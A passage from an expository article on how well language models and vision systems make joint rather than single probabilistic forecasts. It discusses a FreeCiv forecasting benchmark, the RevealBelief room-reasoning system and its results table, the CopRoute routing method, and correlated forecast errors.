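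In the same way, a reader of the report may infer from the loss of three cities that a civilization's army was badly placed from the start. Some of the models' large changes may therefore have been reasonable. It's unclear from the scores how many were, because Lee and colleagues didn't draw the facts at random from the replays. They favoured dramatic facts and allowed ones that were true in only 10% of the replays. If the civilization was strong and unlikely to lose three cities, a reader who took the loss as a sign of weakness would be misled.

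A fairer test would generate many different games that fit the same report and draw both the fact and the outcome from them. The models would then have the same information as the forecaster they are judged against.

Another limitation is that Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting each model supported, or a budget of 1,024 tokens for models that only accept a budget. Four models offered no control over reasoning. In the protein experiment by Filbry and colleagues, reasoning at length greatly improved models' updates, so the FreeCiv results may understate what the same models can do. When Lee and colleagues gave seven models more reasoning on 200 single questions, five improved, but none by more than 0.022. They didn't test the effect of more reasoning on questions with revealed facts.

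### From one conditional probability to a joint prediction

The FreeCiv test covers only part of a joint prediction, because the models didn't first give a probability for the fact. With that number, a tester could fill in the whole table by the chain rule. If a model gives the fact a probability of 0.4 and raises the event's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 after learning the fact, its implied probability of both is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

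The extra question would also reveal some changes that are too large. If the model moved from 0.3 to 0.8 instead, the probability of both events would be 0.32, which is more than the 0.3 it first gave to the one event alone. The replays give the true frequency of all four combinations, so the same games could fully test joint predictions.

In another part of ForecastBench-Sim, models forecast new infections in a simulated epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign. This looks similar to a test of dependence between two answers, but it doesn't measure that. For 22 of 23 models, the forecasts for the vaccinated population did better than reusing the forecasts for the unvaccinated population would have. The campaign had a large effect, and the prompt stated how well the vaccine worked. In one region, vaccinating half the population reduced the median number of new infections over 20 days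 from 1,669 to 388.

However, a campaign imposed from outside provides no evidence about hidden causes. Seeing rain in town A is evidence of rain in town B, but spraying town A with water isn't. A model could therefore predict the effects of an action well and still judge poorly how two uncertain answers are related.

### Questions about a partly hidden room

The clearest measured contrast between single and joint predictions comes from computer vision. RevealBelief, Wang and colleagues' system, is given a few photographs of a room and answers questions about objects that may be out of sight. It samples 1,024 complete versions of the room that could fit the photographs. The probability of an answer is the share of versions in which it is true. The system uses the same versions for every question, so they act as a shared index like the one that links questions in an ensemble or an epinet.

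The joint test used groups of three questions, but two of the three always had the same answer, as with "Is the red object left of the blue one?" and "Is the blue object right of the red one?" Only four combinations were possible, so in effect this was a test on pairs. These are the results on simulated rooms, with the ECE and the single log loss measured on single questions:

| System | ECE | Single log loss | Joint log loss |
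|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts answers directly | 0.0085 | 0.438 | 0.601 |
| Predicts rooms | 0.0076 | 0.439 | 0.588 |
| Predicts rooms, with joint training | 0.0068 | 0.427 | 0.496 |
| RevealBelief | 0.0067 | 0.406 | 0.421 |

The four systems' joint log losses ranged from 0.421 to 0.601, although all four had an ECE below one percentage point and so differed little in single-question calibration.

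The third system added joint training to the second, so it also learned from combinations of answers to related questions. This lowered the joint loss by 0.092 and the single loss by 0.012. If the questions in the joint test were about as hard as the others, better predictions on two distinct questions taken separately would account for about 0.024 of the joint improvement, twice the single improvement. The remaining 0.068 or so would come from better predictions of how the answers are related.

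Joint training alone isn't enough, because the system that predicted answers directly was also trained jointly and still had the worst joint score. RevealBelief adds a "teacher" that is given four extra photographs during training. The teacher's probabilities for the possible rooms help the main system learn which rooms are plausible when it has fewer photographs.

Wang and colleagues also separate errors in the probabilities assigned to the rooms from errors in working out what each room implies. In the rain example, a forecaster could know exactly how a weather front affects each town but badly misjudge how likely the front is, or the reverse. Testing only the final joint prediction doesn't distinguish between these errors.

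In a test of the second kind of error, the language model Qwen3-VL answered questions about 32 of the candidate rooms, and its probabilities were averaged. It first read only a coded description of each room. When it also saw four computer-generated pictures of each room, its Brier score improved from 0.1433 to 0.1398 on simulated rooms and from 0.1681 to 0.1651 on scans of real ones. The rooms and their weights were the same both times, so the improvement came from reading the rooms more accurately.

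Better reading can't correct the probabilities of the candidate rooms. In one example, the correct probability that a box stood on a hidden chair was 0.72, but RevealBelief gave 0.18, then 0.17 after another photograph in which the chair was still hidden. Generating more pictures of its candidate rooms would not have helped, because too few of those rooms contained the box.

The results on pairs show that systems with similar calibration on single questions can differ widely on pairs, and that training on joint answers can help. They don't show how well an ordinary language model would do on pairs. The systems were trained on 150,000 simulated rooms, and the questions came from a few families, such as direction, distance and support. The main results for Qwen3-VL are scores on single questions.

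### Errors shared across questions and across models

Two models' errors can be correlated even if each model's errors on different questions are not. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 45% of the time. Each model is then right 70% of the time overall. If the two models' errors are independent on any given question, both are wrong on 15% of questions, compared with 9% if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between the two models' errors is about 0.3, but one model's errors on two randomly chosen questions are uncorrelated.

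Kasa and colleagues' method, CopRoute, uses the errors that language models share to decide which models to call, so that at least one is likely to answer a query correctly. It ranks the models by how many queries each one answers correctly that the earlier ones missed. With the same limit on the risk that every model called is wrong, it typically made 24% fewer calls than a leading method that judges each model separately. This result doesn't show whether a single model that gets one question wrong is likely to get the next one wrong too.

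Evidence on one model's errors across questions is harder to interpret. Ali's repeated runs couldn't detect errors due to a shared gap in knowledge. The FreeCiv results do show that errors can cluster when a model's forecasts are too low for a whole type of question. On questions about whether one civilization would be ahead of another, the 24 models' forecasts were right on average. On questions about events and thresholds, such as whether a civilization would have at least a certain number of cities, the forecasts averaged 0.21 to 0.26 too low.

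Such a bias can look like missing dependence, as with the history and chemistry questions. If two of these questions had independent outcomes, the bias would still produce an average residual product between 0.04 and 0.07, compared with 0.11 from the real dependence in the rain example.

The bias matters to anyone who relies on several forecasts at once. Lee and colleagues also asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in US states, using historical records for seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, the outcome was above the model's 75th percentile 82% of the time, when it should have been above it at most 25% of the time. If two forecasts were calibrated and their outcomes independent, both outcomes would be above the 75th percentile about 6% of the time. At the observed rate of 82%, both must be above it in at least 64% of pairs, however the forecasts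 are paired.
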